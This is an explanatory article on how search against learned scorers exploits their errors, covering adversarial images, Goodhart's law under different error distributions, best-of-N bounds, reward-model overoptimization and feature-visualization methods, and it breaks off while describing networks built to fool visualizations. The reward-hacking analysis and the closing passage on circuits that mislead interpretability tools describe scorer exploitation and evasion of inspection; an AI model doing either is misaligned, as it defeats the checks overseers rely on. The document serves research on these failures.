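# How optimization at inference time exploits learned objectives, and how refiners trained end to end differ

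## Learned scorers, optimizers that run at inference time, and trained refiners

Many AI systems find an answer by searching for the candidate that a trained network rates highest. This works when the ratings are right, but the search also tends to find candidates that the network overrates. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) optimized a mosaic of colour blocks against an image classifier until the classifier labelled it a tabby cat with probability 0.99, although the picture was still just a mosaic.

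Researchers have known about this effect for more than a decade. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) repeatedly mutated images, keeping a mutant whenever the network scored it higher than the current best. The resulting images were meaningless to human viewers, but the network assigned them to classes with over 99% confidence. Such images are *adversarial inputs*, meaning inputs found by optimization that a network gets wrong, often with high confidence.

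In both experiments the classifier serves as a *scorer*, a trained network that gives each candidate a number, which some other process tries to raise or lower. Other scorers include reward models, which estimate how much people would like a chatbot's reply; verifiers, which estimate whether a solution is correct; and networks that predict how far a robot's plan will end from its goal. When low numbers mark good candidates, the number is usually called an *energy*.

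Let x be the problem (here, "a picture of a tabby cat"), y a candidate answer (some picture), and s(x, y; φ) the score, where φ is the network's weights. The *true objective*, u(x, y), is the quality the scorer's makers wanted it to estimate, in this case whether y really shows a tabby cat. Training can only compare s with labels on examples, which come from the *training distribution*. In both experiments the examples came from ImageNet, which holds 1.3 million natural photographs in 1,000 classes. On photographs like these s tracks u fairly well, though AlexNet, the network that Nguyen and colleagues fooled, still got 42.6% of its first guesses wrong. A colour mosaic is *off-distribution*, meaning unlike the training data, and almost nothing in the training loss penalizes a high cat score for a mosaic.

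Training changes φ. For each weight, an algorithm called backpropagation works out how much the loss would change if that weight moved a little, and the weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This list of sensitivities is the gradient with respect to the weights. The same algorithm can also hold the weights still and work out how much the score would change if each number in the picture moved a little. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels with three colour values per pixel is a list of 196,608 numbers, so the gradient with respect to the input has 196,608 entries. Gradient ascent adds a small multiple η of it to the picture, over and over:

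y ← y + η · ∂s(x, y; φ)/∂y

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes this procedure for image classifiers and presents it as ordinary training, except that the image is optimized while the weights stay fixed. The search starts from an all-zero image and maximizes the class score minus a penalty, λ‖y‖². The penalty keeps pixel values small but carries no information about what the class looks like. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) applies the same update to single units inside a network to see what kind of input activates them.

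### Three ways to produce an answer

The mosaic came from optimizing a candidate against a frozen scorer. Training produces only the scorer, using a loss that measures disagreement with labels or human ratings. *Inference-time optimization* happens after training, when a particular problem arrives, and is the search for a high-scoring answer y to that problem with every weight fixed. The search doesn't have to use gradients. Nguyen and colleagues' mutations needed only the score, and so does *best-of-N*, which draws N candidates from a generator and keeps the one the scorer rates highest. Tian and colleagues point out that planning with a learned world model has the same form, with the actions corresponding to the image, the goal to the class, and the predicted cost to the classifier's score.

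One can instead train a network to output the answer in a single pass, y = h(x; θ), where θ stands for its weights. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, sorts the possible losses into two kinds. Regression-based training needs solved examples. It penalizes the distance between the network's output and a known solution y⋆(x), averaged over problems:

E ‖y⋆(x) − h(x; θ)‖²

Objective-based training doesn't require known solutions. It feeds the network's output into the objective f to be minimized and adjusts θ to lower the average, E f(h(x; θ); x). Regression can fail when a problem has many correct answers or when solutions take too much computation to find. Objective-based training can get stuck in a local optimum. Also, if f is itself a learned scorer, training is a search against that scorer, and the network can learn to exploit the scorer's errors before anyone uses it.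 So a system that runs no search at inference can still have the mosaic problem, depending on what its training loss measured.

A one-pass network does a fixed amount of work at inference, without evaluating an objective. The ImageNet classifier is normally used this way, to map a picture to a label. It became a scorer only because somebody searched for pictures that would raise its output.

A *refiner* falls between a search and a single pass. It keeps a draft answer, applies the same network to it repeatedly, and is trained end to end on the quality of the result. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes a well-known refiner, the Tiny Recursive Model, built for puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. Its network has two layers and at most 7 million parameters. The model holds the puzzle x, the current answer y and a scratchpad z. In each cycle, it updates z six times using x, y and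 z, then rewrites y using y and z. Three cycles make one improvement step, and the model takes up to sixteen steps.

During training, every improvement step ends with a comparison between the current answer and the known solution. The loss is cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct digit a low probability. The next step then starts from the answer and scratchpad that the last one left behind, but no gradient flows back across the boundary. Each step therefore learns one job, to take whatever draft it receives and bring it closer to the solution. Daimi (2026), in *Proximal Targets*, writes the loss for refiners of this type as a sum over passes t and over the empty cells i of the puzzle:

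L = Σₜ Σᵢ −log pₜ(i, yᵢ)

where pₜ(i, yᵢ) is the probability that pass t gives to the target value yᵢ in cell i. Inference is the same loop with the loss removed.

The Tiny Recursive Model has something like a scorer, a small extra output that estimates whether the current answer is right. Training uses this estimate to decide when to move on to the next puzzle. But no step changes the draft to raise the estimate, which is how a refiner differs from a search. The approach works well on the type of puzzle the model was trained on. After training on about 1,000 hard Sudoku puzzles, the model solved 87.4% of a test set of 423,000, against 55.0% for its larger predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) reports 94.2% on the same benchmark with a newer refiner of 7 million parameters.

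### Direct and amortized optimization

Direct optimization searches for a solution to each problem as it arises. Amortized optimization trains a network beforehand on many problems of the same kind, and the network can then map a new problem to a solution with little computation. The term comes from accounting, where amortizing a cost means spreading it out.

The distinction grew up in variational inference, a branch of statistics. Suppose a model explains each observation d by a hidden cause z. One would like to know p(z | d), the probabilities of the possible causes given the observation, but computing them exactly is usually out of reach. Variational inference picks a simpler distribution q(z) and makes it as close to p(z | d) as it can. The measure of closeness is the *KL divergence*, a number in nats (the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms) that is zero when two distributions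 agree and grows as one moves away from the other. The following identity makes the task feasible:

log p(d) = KL(q ‖ p(z | d)) + B(q, d)

Here B is the average of log p(d, z) − log q(z) over causes z drawn from q, and we can estimate it. The left side does not depend on q, so any change to q that raises B lowers the KL divergence by the same amount.

One can maximize B separately for each observation, adjusting the parameters of q until B stops rising. Or one can train a single network that reads d and outputs q, using B averaged over a dataset as the training objective. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, took the second approach with a network they called a recognition model, which removed the need for a computationally intensive iterative procedure at every data point. In the same year, Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*,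 used the phrase "amortized inference" for computation done in advance so that later questions can be answered quickly.

People seem to do something similar. *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014) reproduces a blotchy photograph of a dalmatian that most viewers cannot make out at first. Once they have found the dog, they see it immediately every time they look. A "memoryless" algorithm, the paper's term for one that treats each question separately, would have to find the dog from scratch each time.

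In *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (2020), Millidge, Seth and colleagues applied the distinction between iterative and amortized inference to agents that learn from reward. They classed planners, which search for a sequence of actions in each new situation, as iterative, and policies, which are networks that map a situation directly to an action, as amortized. In 2022, Beren Millidge restated the distinction as one between direct and amortized optimization and drew conclusions from it about AI safety. A chess program that searches the tree of possible moves optimizes directly. A network that has learned good moves from many games uses amortized optimization, so how well it plays in an unfamiliar position depends on how well it generalizes from those games.

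Objective-based training and direct optimization are closely related. Amos notes that if the dataset contains a single problem, and the "network" is just a list of adjustable numbers that it outputs as its answer, then objective-based training by gradient descent is direct optimization of that answer. With amortization, many problems share the same weights.

Amortization can save a lot of time. In Amos's example, on a small model of handwritten digits, the amortized network handles a batch of 1,024 inference problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds. In drug design, according to *Amortized Molecular Optimization via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), a search method called GenMol needs 20 to 25 minutes to optimize molecules around one chemical scaffold. The amortized alternative takes four to five hours to train and then needs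 no further calls to the program that scores molecules, so it saves time overall after about ten to fifteen scaffolds.

Many systems combine the two. Amos calls a model *semi-amortized* if it learns from many problems but still uses the objective at inference, for instance by learning a good starting point and then taking a few gradient steps from it. *Memory-Computation Tradeoffs in Semi Amortized Parametric Optimization* (2026) treats this as a tradeoff between information prepared in advance and K steps of computation at inference, where K = 0 is full amortization.

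Whether a system can exploit its own scorer depends on whether some process at inference changes the answer to improve its score. The number of steps tells us little about this. A refiner may run sixteen steps on a puzzle, but none of them evaluates an objective, so it counts as fully amortized under Amos's definition. The older label "iterative" can therefore mislead, because it describes refiners too.

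### The answer and the score

Put s and u on the same scale and split the score into truth and error:

s(x, y; φ) = u(x, y) + e(x, y)

A search ranks candidates only by the sum of u and e, so a higher score may come from u, meaning the answer improved, or from e. *Exploitation* is a rise in the score that comes from the error. *Overoptimization* is search that continues after the true objective has stopped improving, while the score still rises. With unlimited computation, a direct optimizer finds the maximum of s, which for a cat classifier need not be a photograph of a cat or of anything else.

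The damage from exploiting a learned objective varies considerably between systems. Tian and colleagues found that, with some planners, longer searches kept lowering the predicted cost but failed on up to half of the problems already solved. The system in *Breaking Diffusion* (2026) fares much better, although it also relies on a learned energy. It partly scrambles its current draft, rebuilds a complete candidate and keeps the candidate only if its energy is lower. In one arithmetic puzzle the energy favours an invalid draft, because it measures how well each symbol fits its context and does not check the sum, but such ranking errors are rare overall. The system probably does better partly because every candidate comes from the model's own generator, which leaves the search little room to reach meaningless outputs that score well.

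Refiners can also get worse with more computation. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) tested the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which was trained on very hard Sudoku puzzles, on extremely easy ones with only a single row or a single cell blank. The model often reached the right answer early and then changed it to a wrong one in later steps, and it stayed stable on only about 75% of these puzzles. On hard puzzles like those in its training set, it kept a correct answer once it reached one. This is an off-distribution failure, like the mosaic, but no optimizer was needed to find it, and the model was not maximizing a score when it happened.

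Extra computation at inference may improve a direct optimizer's answer or only its score, depending on the errors the scorer makes among the candidates the search can reach. A refiner has no score to inflate, so extra computation helps as long as each pass leaves fewer mistakes than there were in the refiner's own previous draft.

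## Why maximizing a learned score selects for its errors

With the score split into true value and error, s = u + e, a short calculation shows why a search tends to pick candidates that the scorer overrates. Let a be the candidate with the highest score and b the candidate with the highest true value. Because a wins on score, u(a) + e(a) is at least u(b) + e(b), and rearranging gives

u(b) − u(a) ≤ e(a) − e(b)

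The left side is the true value that the search gives up by choosing a. It can't be negative, because b is the best candidate, so the right side can't be negative either. Whenever the search misses the best candidate, it picks one with a larger error.

This holds for any scorer and any set of candidates. Social scientists call the wider pattern Goodhart's law and usually quote Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." How much the search loses depends on how common large errors are relative to large true values.

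### Normally distributed errors

Suppose a generator produces many candidates whose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The scorer's errors follow the same distribution, independently of the true values. One can treat the search as a filter that keeps only candidates with a certain high score, and ask how good those candidates are on average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula that in this case reduces to

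E[u | s] = s · Var(u) / (Var(u) + Var(e))

where E[u | s] is the average true value among candidates with score s. With both variances equal to 1, the fraction is one half. A candidate that scores 4 therefore has an expected true value of 2, and the other 2 points are error.

The even split comes from the shape of the normal distribution. The probability density of a pair (u, e) is proportional to exp(−(u² + e²)/2), which makes the pair (2, 2) about 55 times as likely as (4, 0) or (0, 4). *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 essay, explains that very large values of either part are so improbable that a high total is most likely to come from a moderate amount of each.

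About one candidate in 430 scores above 4. The best of 400 candidates has a true value of about 3 on average, but the one with the highest score has a true value of about 2.1 on average. A better scorer narrows the gap. If the error variance falls to 0.25, a candidate that scores 4 has an expected true value of 3.2.

In this model, searching harder always raises true value, but only by half a point for each extra point of score. Gao and colleagues point out that errors of this kind could not by themselves make the true objective fall. In their experiments with language models it rose and then fell, so something else must have contributed.

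### Heavy-tailed errors

One candidate explanation is that large errors are more common than a normal distribution allows. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a score that adds an exponentially distributed error to a true value spread evenly between 0 and 1. Raising the minimum score for selection increases the expected true value at first. Once the minimum exceeds 1, raising it further removes the same fraction of candidates at every true value, so the distribution of true values among those left stays the same. If the average error is 0.1, the expected true value levels off at 0.9 while the score keeps rising.

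If the error has still thicker tails, the expected true value eventually falls back toward the average as the score rises. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the true value is normal, as before, but the error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger x with probability 1/x³. The expected true value is then about 1.3 among candidates that score above 3, about 0.3 among those above 10, and only 0.03 among those above 100. An error above 10 occurs once in a thousand candidates and a true value above 10 about once in 10²³, so almost every candidate with a very high score is an ordinary one with a huge error.

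Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. They assume that true value and error are independent, that the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and that the tail of the true value is sufficiently lighter. As the required score rises, the expected true value then returns to the average over all candidates, so extreme selection does no better than random choice. They also prove that if the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, harder selection raises the expected true value without limit.

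Selecting the highest-scoring candidates can backfire even when score and true value are highly correlated. For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest as a rough rule that, with correlation ρ, keeping a top fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. Under this rule, a correlation of 0.99 requires keeping at least the top 14%, and safely keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

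It isn't clear whether real scorers have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked roughly normal. Scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read) were harder to classify. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. Still, overoptimization should not happen if the errors are both light-tailed and independent of the true value, and Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably aren't independent.

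### Errors that depend on the candidate

Nearly all high-scoring candidates can be mediocre even when the scorer is unbiased at every level of true value and its errors have light tails. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true values are normal with variance 1. The scorer is exactly right about candidates with true values outside the range from −1 to 1, but its errors on the mediocre candidates inside that range are normal with variance 4. About one candidate in 800 scores above 6 because of an error, while only one in a billion has a true value above 6.

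When a score's errors depend on the true value, selecting harder can make the result worse, not just stop improving it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructs a case in which the true value cannot fall below zero and the errors are heavy-tailed, with the largest tending to land on the least valuable candidates. As selection gets harder, the expected true value falls towards zero, so the search eventually does worse than picking at random.

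They also extend the normal case to errors that correlate with the true value:

E[u | s] ≈ s · (Var(u) + Cov(u, e)) / (Var(u) + Var(e) + 2 Cov(u, e))

for high scores, where the covariance Cov(u, e) is positive if large errors tend to go with large true values. The multiplier of s is the same at every score. A scorer of this kind is therefore either useful at every level of selection or harmful at every level, and correlation alone can't produce a rise followed by a fall. For that, the scorer has to be reliable among some candidates and unreliable among others, and the search has to move from one group to the other.

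Off-distribution error fits this description. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns to reward length because the longer answers in its training data are always better. Selecting for a high score first favors longer and better answers, then answers longer than any in the training data, where extra length stops helping. They attribute most of the fall in their experiments to such errors.

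### Why gradients find more error than chance does

The search described so far draws candidates at random, so it finds large errors only by chance. But a network's errors are a fixed function of its input, so a search can also reach them by following the gradient of the score with respect to the input. This gradient points in the direction in which the score rises fastest, even if the whole rise is error.

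Training does little to control that direction, because a function's values at a finite number of training examples put no limit on its slopes there. For example, a linear scorer multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If every training picture has a black border, with pixel values of zero, the weights on the border have no effect on any training output. The loss does not depend on them, so plain gradient descent leaves them at their random starting values. A search that can brighten the border will raise the score through those weights, even though the training data contains no evidence about whether a brighter border should score higher.

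Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so the data vary very little in the direction of fine, pixel-by-pixel noise and only weakly constrain a scorer's gradient in that direction. Nonlinear scorers can also have poorly constrained gradients. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) reproduces a proof by Srinivas and Fleuret that a classifier's input gradients can be changed arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy.

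According to *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023), the ideal classifier divides the probability of a picture under one class by the sum of its probabilities under all classes. For an input that could not have come from any class, these probabilities are all zero, so even the ideal classifier's output is undefined. A real network's output for such an input depends on its architecture, its starting weights and how it happened to extrapolate from the data.

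The size of the effect comes from the number of input dimensions. Take a linear scorer for pictures of 10,000 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1 and weights with an average absolute value of 0.01. Change every pixel by 0.05, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each pixel then adds 0.05 times the size of its weight, and the score rises by

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5

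If the score is the log-odds that the picture shows a cat, a rise of 5 points from −2.5 to 2.5 takes the probability from 8% to 92%. When a change of 5% of the brightness range causes this rise, nearly all of the rise is error, because the change is hard to see and the true value stays about the same.

Changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same absolute value, randomly adding or subtracting 0.05 at each pixel typically moves the score by only 0.05, a hundredth as much as changes aligned with the weights. The aligned effect grows in proportion to the number of pixels and the random effect only with its square root, so the gap widens as pictures get larger.

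The same problem can arise whenever people optimize an input against a fitted network. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, review methods for designing proteins, materials and other objects from a fixed set of past measurements. A common approach fits a network to the measurements, then uses gradient ascent to raise the network's predicted score for a design. They warn that this search can exploit the network's inaccuracies in regions without measurements.

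### How far each search can reach

Best-of-N can only return an output that its generator produced. The chance that a given output appears among N draws is at most N times its chance of appearing in one, so best-of-N multiplies the probability of any output (or the probability density, for continuous outputs) by at most N. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves this bound. If the generator produces some nonsense text once in a billion draws, best-of-400 returns it at most once in 2.5 million tries, no matter how highly the scorer rates it.

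There is also a limit on how far best-of-N can move the whole distribution of outputs. Let q be the fraction of the generator's outputs that score below a given one. A single draw is equally likely to land at any q between 0 and 1. The best of N draws has density N·q^(N−1), since the other N − 1 draws must all score lower. The KL divergence from the generator is the average of the logarithm of this density, log N + (N − 1) log q, over the winners. The average of log q for the winners is −1/N, which gives

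KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 400 this comes to about 5.0 nats, and even N = 60,000 gives only about 10. The calculation assumes that no two draws tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the formula is an upper bound; earlier papers had treated it as exact. In their simplest example, the generator has two equally likely outputs, and the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same upper bound, and bounds for several other measures of divergence.

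The limit on density is the more useful protection, because when scores are heavy-tailed, a system can exploit them heavily while its KL divergence stays small. Suppose scores exceed x with probability 1/x³, so that one output in a billion scores above 1,000. A system that returned such outputs 1% of the time would raise its average score by roughly 10 or more, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with heavy-tailed scores, the average score can be arbitrarily high while the KL divergence is arbitrarily close to zero. Best-of-400 can't do this, because it can raise a probability of one in a billion to at most 400 in a billion.

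Gradient ascent on the input has no bound of either kind. It moves the candidate directly and can end at a point the generator would never produce, which makes the KL divergence infinite. In the example with 10,000 pixels of equal weight, picking the best of 400 random patterns of ±0.05 raises the score by about 0.15, while following the gradient raises it by 5. Only one of the 2^10,000 possible patterns raises the score that much, so random draws would never find it.

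An experiment on text partly tests this comparison. Kwa and colleagues used gradients to guide a search for token sequences that Starling 7B-alpha would rate highly. The best sequence had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the base language model, so finding it by random sampling would take around 10^582 draws on average. But it scored only 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for the base model. The search had gone extremely far from ordinary text and gained little. A search far from the data can exploit the scorer only if the scorer greatly overrates some outputs there and the search finds them. Gradients are probably a rougher guide for text than for pictures, because tokens can't change by small amounts.

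### When the argument fails

The inequality at the start of this section also shows when a search is safe. If the error is at most δ in either direction for every candidate the search can reach, then e(a) − e(b) is at most 2δ, so the search loses at most 2δ of true value, however long it runs. A program that checks formal proofs comes close to δ = 0 if the true objective is just that the proof be valid, so even a very long search against it loses almost no true value.

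Large errors can be harmless too. A scorer that gives every candidate twice its true value is badly wrong about the best ones, but it ranks all the candidates correctly. Majka and El-Mhamdi call a case *benign* if the score becomes less and less informative among the top candidates while their true value still goes up. Independent, normally distributed errors are an example.

The search may also never leave the region where the scorer is accurate. Best-of-N with a modest N mostly stays there, provided the scorer's training data resemble the generator's outputs. But a modest N can also miss the best answers, since the generator may rarely produce them. Huang and colleagues point out that a larger N makes both a good answer and a badly overrated one more likely to appear among the samples.

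Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more training data both reduced overoptimization, but improving the scorer may only delay exploitation. Let ε be the scorer's root-mean-square error on the generator's outputs. Since best-of-N makes no output more than N times as likely, the mean squared error among the selected outputs is at most N·ε², and their root-mean-square error is at most ε√N. With ε = 0.05 and N = 400, that limit is 1, which is already the largest possible error for a score between 0 and 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Halving ε halves the limit, but quadrupling N brings it back to 1. Many scorers will do better than this worst case, though Huang and colleagues construct examples in which the loss does grow at this rate.

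A gradient search can exploit a scorer even when the scorer's average error is very low. If a scorer overrates one candidate in a billion by 1,000 points, this adds only 0.001 to its mean squared error, so training and ordinary tests would probably not reveal it. Best-of-400 would almost never find that candidate, but a gradient search may follow the gradient straight to it. The error has to be small everywhere, including where there are no data, to rule out exploitation by an unrestricted search. More data of the same kind don't ensure this, so some methods train the scorer on the inputs that the search finds.

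## Gradient ascent on image classifiers and the artifacts of feature visualization

Researchers run gradient ascent on images mainly to find out what parts of a network respond to. The technique, called *feature visualization* or activation maximization, uses one unit's activation as the score. A unit can be a single neuron, a channel (a group of neurons that apply the same filter at every position in the image) or the output for a class. The search starts from random noise and takes hundreds or thousands of gradient steps on the pixels.

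A hidden unit has no label like "tabby cat", so the closest thing to a true objective for it is a picture of whatever activates it in real photographs.

The choice of which score to maximize affects the picture. A classifier first gives every class a raw score, or logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Optimization can therefore raise a class's probability just by lowering the other logits. If all 1,000 logits are equal, each class has a probability of 0.1%, and lowering every logit except the one for "tabby cat" by 10 raises that class's probability to 96%. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, got better pictures by maximizing the logit instead of the probability, though they weren't sure that this shortcut was the reason.

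### High-frequency patterns

Even with a good choice of score, plain ascent rarely gives a legible picture. Olah and colleagues got images full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns that activated the unit strongly. Tuning the step size didn't help. When the ascent ran for long enough, the images usually also showed some of what the unit detects in photographs, but the fine patterns dominated. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that plain ascent still often produces such artifacts. Ascent on adversarially trained classifiers produces them less often.

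Part of the cause is the architecture. Many classifiers shrink the picture as they process it, for example with a *strided convolution*, which moves a small filter across the picture and skips some positions. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example. A 2-by-2 filter has the weights 1 and 1 in its top row and 1 and −1 in its bottom row, and it moves two pixels at a time across a 16-by-16 picture. The score is the sum of the filter's outputs. Since the filter's positions don't overlap, each pixel is multiplied by only one weight, and that weight is its gradient. The gradient is −1 at the bottom right of every 2-by-2 block and 1 at the other three pixels, which makes a regular grid. If the filter moved one pixel at a time, every pixel away from the border would be multiplied by each of the four weights in turn. Its gradient would be their sum, 2, and the grid would disappear.

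A 1-by-1 filter that moves two positions at a time is the extreme case, because three-quarters of the positions receive no gradient from it. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that ResNet50, a widely used classifier, contains such filters.

Max-pooling also shrinks the picture, by keeping only the largest value in each small window. The window's whole gradient goes to that one position, whereas average pooling spreads it evenly. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) measured the gradient layer by layer in a ResNet50 and found that its high-frequency content jumped at each max-pooling step. Average pooling reduced the effect. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, so this part of the pattern doesn't depend on what the network has learned. Training does little to remove it, since photographs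 hardly constrain a network's response to fine noise.

### What each constraint forbids

Researchers get legible pictures by restricting the search or changing its path. The simplest restriction is a frequency penalty, which subtracts the differences between neighbouring pixels from the score. Blurring the picture after every step has the same effect indirectly. Both methods suppress fine noise, but they also suppress the sharp edges that real objects have. A bilateral filter partly fixes this by smoothing the picture while preserving its edges.

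With random transformations, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the picture slightly before each step, so the picture has to activate the unit from many positions. This rules out patterns that depend on an exact alignment with the network's grid. In the example with the 2-by-2 filter, changing every pixel by 0.05 along the gradient raises the score by 0.2 per block. If the resulting pattern shifts by one pixel across, down or diagonally, it adds nothing, because its gains and losses cancel. Averaged over the four possible alignments, the gain is only 0.05 per block. Brightening every pixel by 0.05 adds 0.1 per block at every alignment, so under random shifts it raises the score more than the gradient pattern does.

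*Fourier parameterization* represents the image as a sum of waves, with broad shapes in the low frequencies and fine detail in the high ones. The optimizer adjusts the waves' coefficients instead of the pixels. To form the image, the method multiplies each coefficient by a fixed weight that is larger for low frequencies. Under plain gradient ascent, each wave's step is proportional to the square of its weight, so a wave with a tenth of another's weight changes a hundredth as much for the same slope.

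This does not rule out any picture, and the highest-scoring picture is the same as before. It changes which patterns develop first, and perhaps which local maximum the search ends in. Olah and colleagues combined it with transformations. In each of 2,560 steps, they shifted the picture by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

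A learned image prior is much stricter. The search runs over the inputs of an image generator, so it can only find pictures that the generator can produce. *DEXTER* (2025), for example, searches for a text prompt that makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, with its weights frozen, produce a picture that activates the chosen neurons. Learned priors give the most realistic results, but it's hard to tell which parts of the picture come from the classifier and which from the generator. A less strict option is to use the generator only for the starting picture. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) does this to visualize features inside a diffusion model, relying on the search to settle at a maximum near its starting point.

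### MACO

Fourier parameterization works less well on larger, newer networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a vision transformer, a newer type of classifier that divides its input image into patches. The resulting images had far more energy in the high frequencies than ImageNet photographs do.

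Their remedy is called MACO, for magnitude-constrained optimization. Each wave k has a magnitude rₖ, which is its strength, and a phase φₖ, which sets where its crests fall. Up to a constant factor, the brightness of the picture at pixel p is

y(p) = Σₖ rₖ · cos(2πk·p + φₖ)

MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over a set of photographs and optimizes only the phases. High-frequency noise can't build up, because no wave can become stronger than it is in a typical photograph. The search can still place edges and shapes by changing the phases, which people mainly rely on to recognize objects. MACO needs only two transformations, random crops and added noise.

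Fel and colleagues also tested whether other classifiers could identify the intended class in the pictures. They made pictures for 500 classes with FlexiViT, a vision transformer, and ran six other networks on them. The networks identified the intended class in 64% to 96% of MACO's pictures, depending on the network, and in 25% to 61% of those made with Fourier parameterization. MACO is still used, for instance in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025).

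### VITAL

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts a picture to match the activations of reference images instead of maximizing the activation. For a class, the references are random photographs of it. For a hidden unit, they are the patches of photographs that activate it most. The method adjusts the picture until its activations in each channel of several layers have a similar distribution to those of the references. To compare two sets of activations, it sorts both and penalizes the squared difference between values of the same rank.

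This penalizes excess activation: if the references have activations of 0, 1 and 5 in some channel, a picture with 5, 5 and 5 gets a large penalty, even though its total activation is higher. Repeating the same pattern across the picture therefore raises the loss, whereas ordinary feature visualization would reward it.

Görgün and colleagues tested the pictures on the network that they were visualizing and on CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text. They also included DeepInversion, an older method that maximizes the class score while matching statistics of the network's activations. For a ResNet50, these are the shares of pictures in which each network recognized the intended class:

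| Method | ResNet50 itself | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier parameterization | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |

CLIP recognized 69.1% of real photographs, so VITAL's score is close to the best that could be expected. DeepInversion seems to have exploited the classifier, because ResNet50 classified every picture as intended but CLIP recognized fewer than a third. With another classifier, DenseNet121, 100% of DeepInversion's pictures were classified as intended, and CLIP recognized 10%.

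MACO's low figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier tests, in which other classifiers recognized 82% to 97% of the pictures that Fel and colleagues made with a ResNet50. The two teams used different versions of the network and different picture sizes, and the results apparently depend on such choices. People did find VITAL's pictures easier to interpret. In a study, 58 participants described pictures in their own words, and their descriptions of VITAL's pictures came closer to the class name than their descriptions of the other methods' pictures.

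### What a legible picture reflects

All but the simplest of these methods add information about photographs that the unit doesn't contain. MACO takes its magnitudes from ImageNet, a generator contributes whatever it learned in training, and VITAL copies the activations of particular photographs. A legible picture therefore reflects the constraint as well as the network.

Görgün and colleagues faced this problem when they visualized hidden units. Suppose a unit responds to birds' beaks, and many of the reference photographs also show grass. Matching the activations then puts grass in the picture, even if grass doesn't affect the unit's response. They therefore weight each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to that response.

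Constraints also lower the score. When Fel and colleagues removed MACO's random crops on FlexiViT, the average logit rose from 5.05 to 8.18, and when they removed the noise as well, it rose to 11.7. The pictures' FID, a measure of their distance from real photographs, rose from 208 to 299 and then 325. The less natural pictures thus score higher on the classifier, although people prefer the legible ones because they know what photographs look like.

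Fel and colleagues warn that a realistic picture doesn't necessarily explain the network. If a classifier relies on a spurious pattern with an unusual frequency spectrum, MACO may be unable to produce it.

A more direct test is whether the pictures help people predict what a network will do. Fel and colleagues showed 174 participants two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and asked which copy would activate a unit more. Participants who had seen MACO's pictures of the unit did better than those who had seen pictures made with Fourier parameterization. The Fourier group did not do significantly better than participants who had seen no visualizations.

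Real photographs may work better still. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked people which of two images would strongly activate part of a network. Participants were right 92% of the time after seeing photographs that activate that part, and clearly less often, though still more than chance, after seeing synthetic images.

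### Fooling circuits

A unit's visualization can also be completely unrelated to what the unit does on photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which this happens. Let F be the activation of a unit that responds to feathers and D that of a unit that responds to donuts. They added a small detector whose output E is 1 for photographs and 0 for the pictures that occur during feature visualization. A new unit then combines the three:

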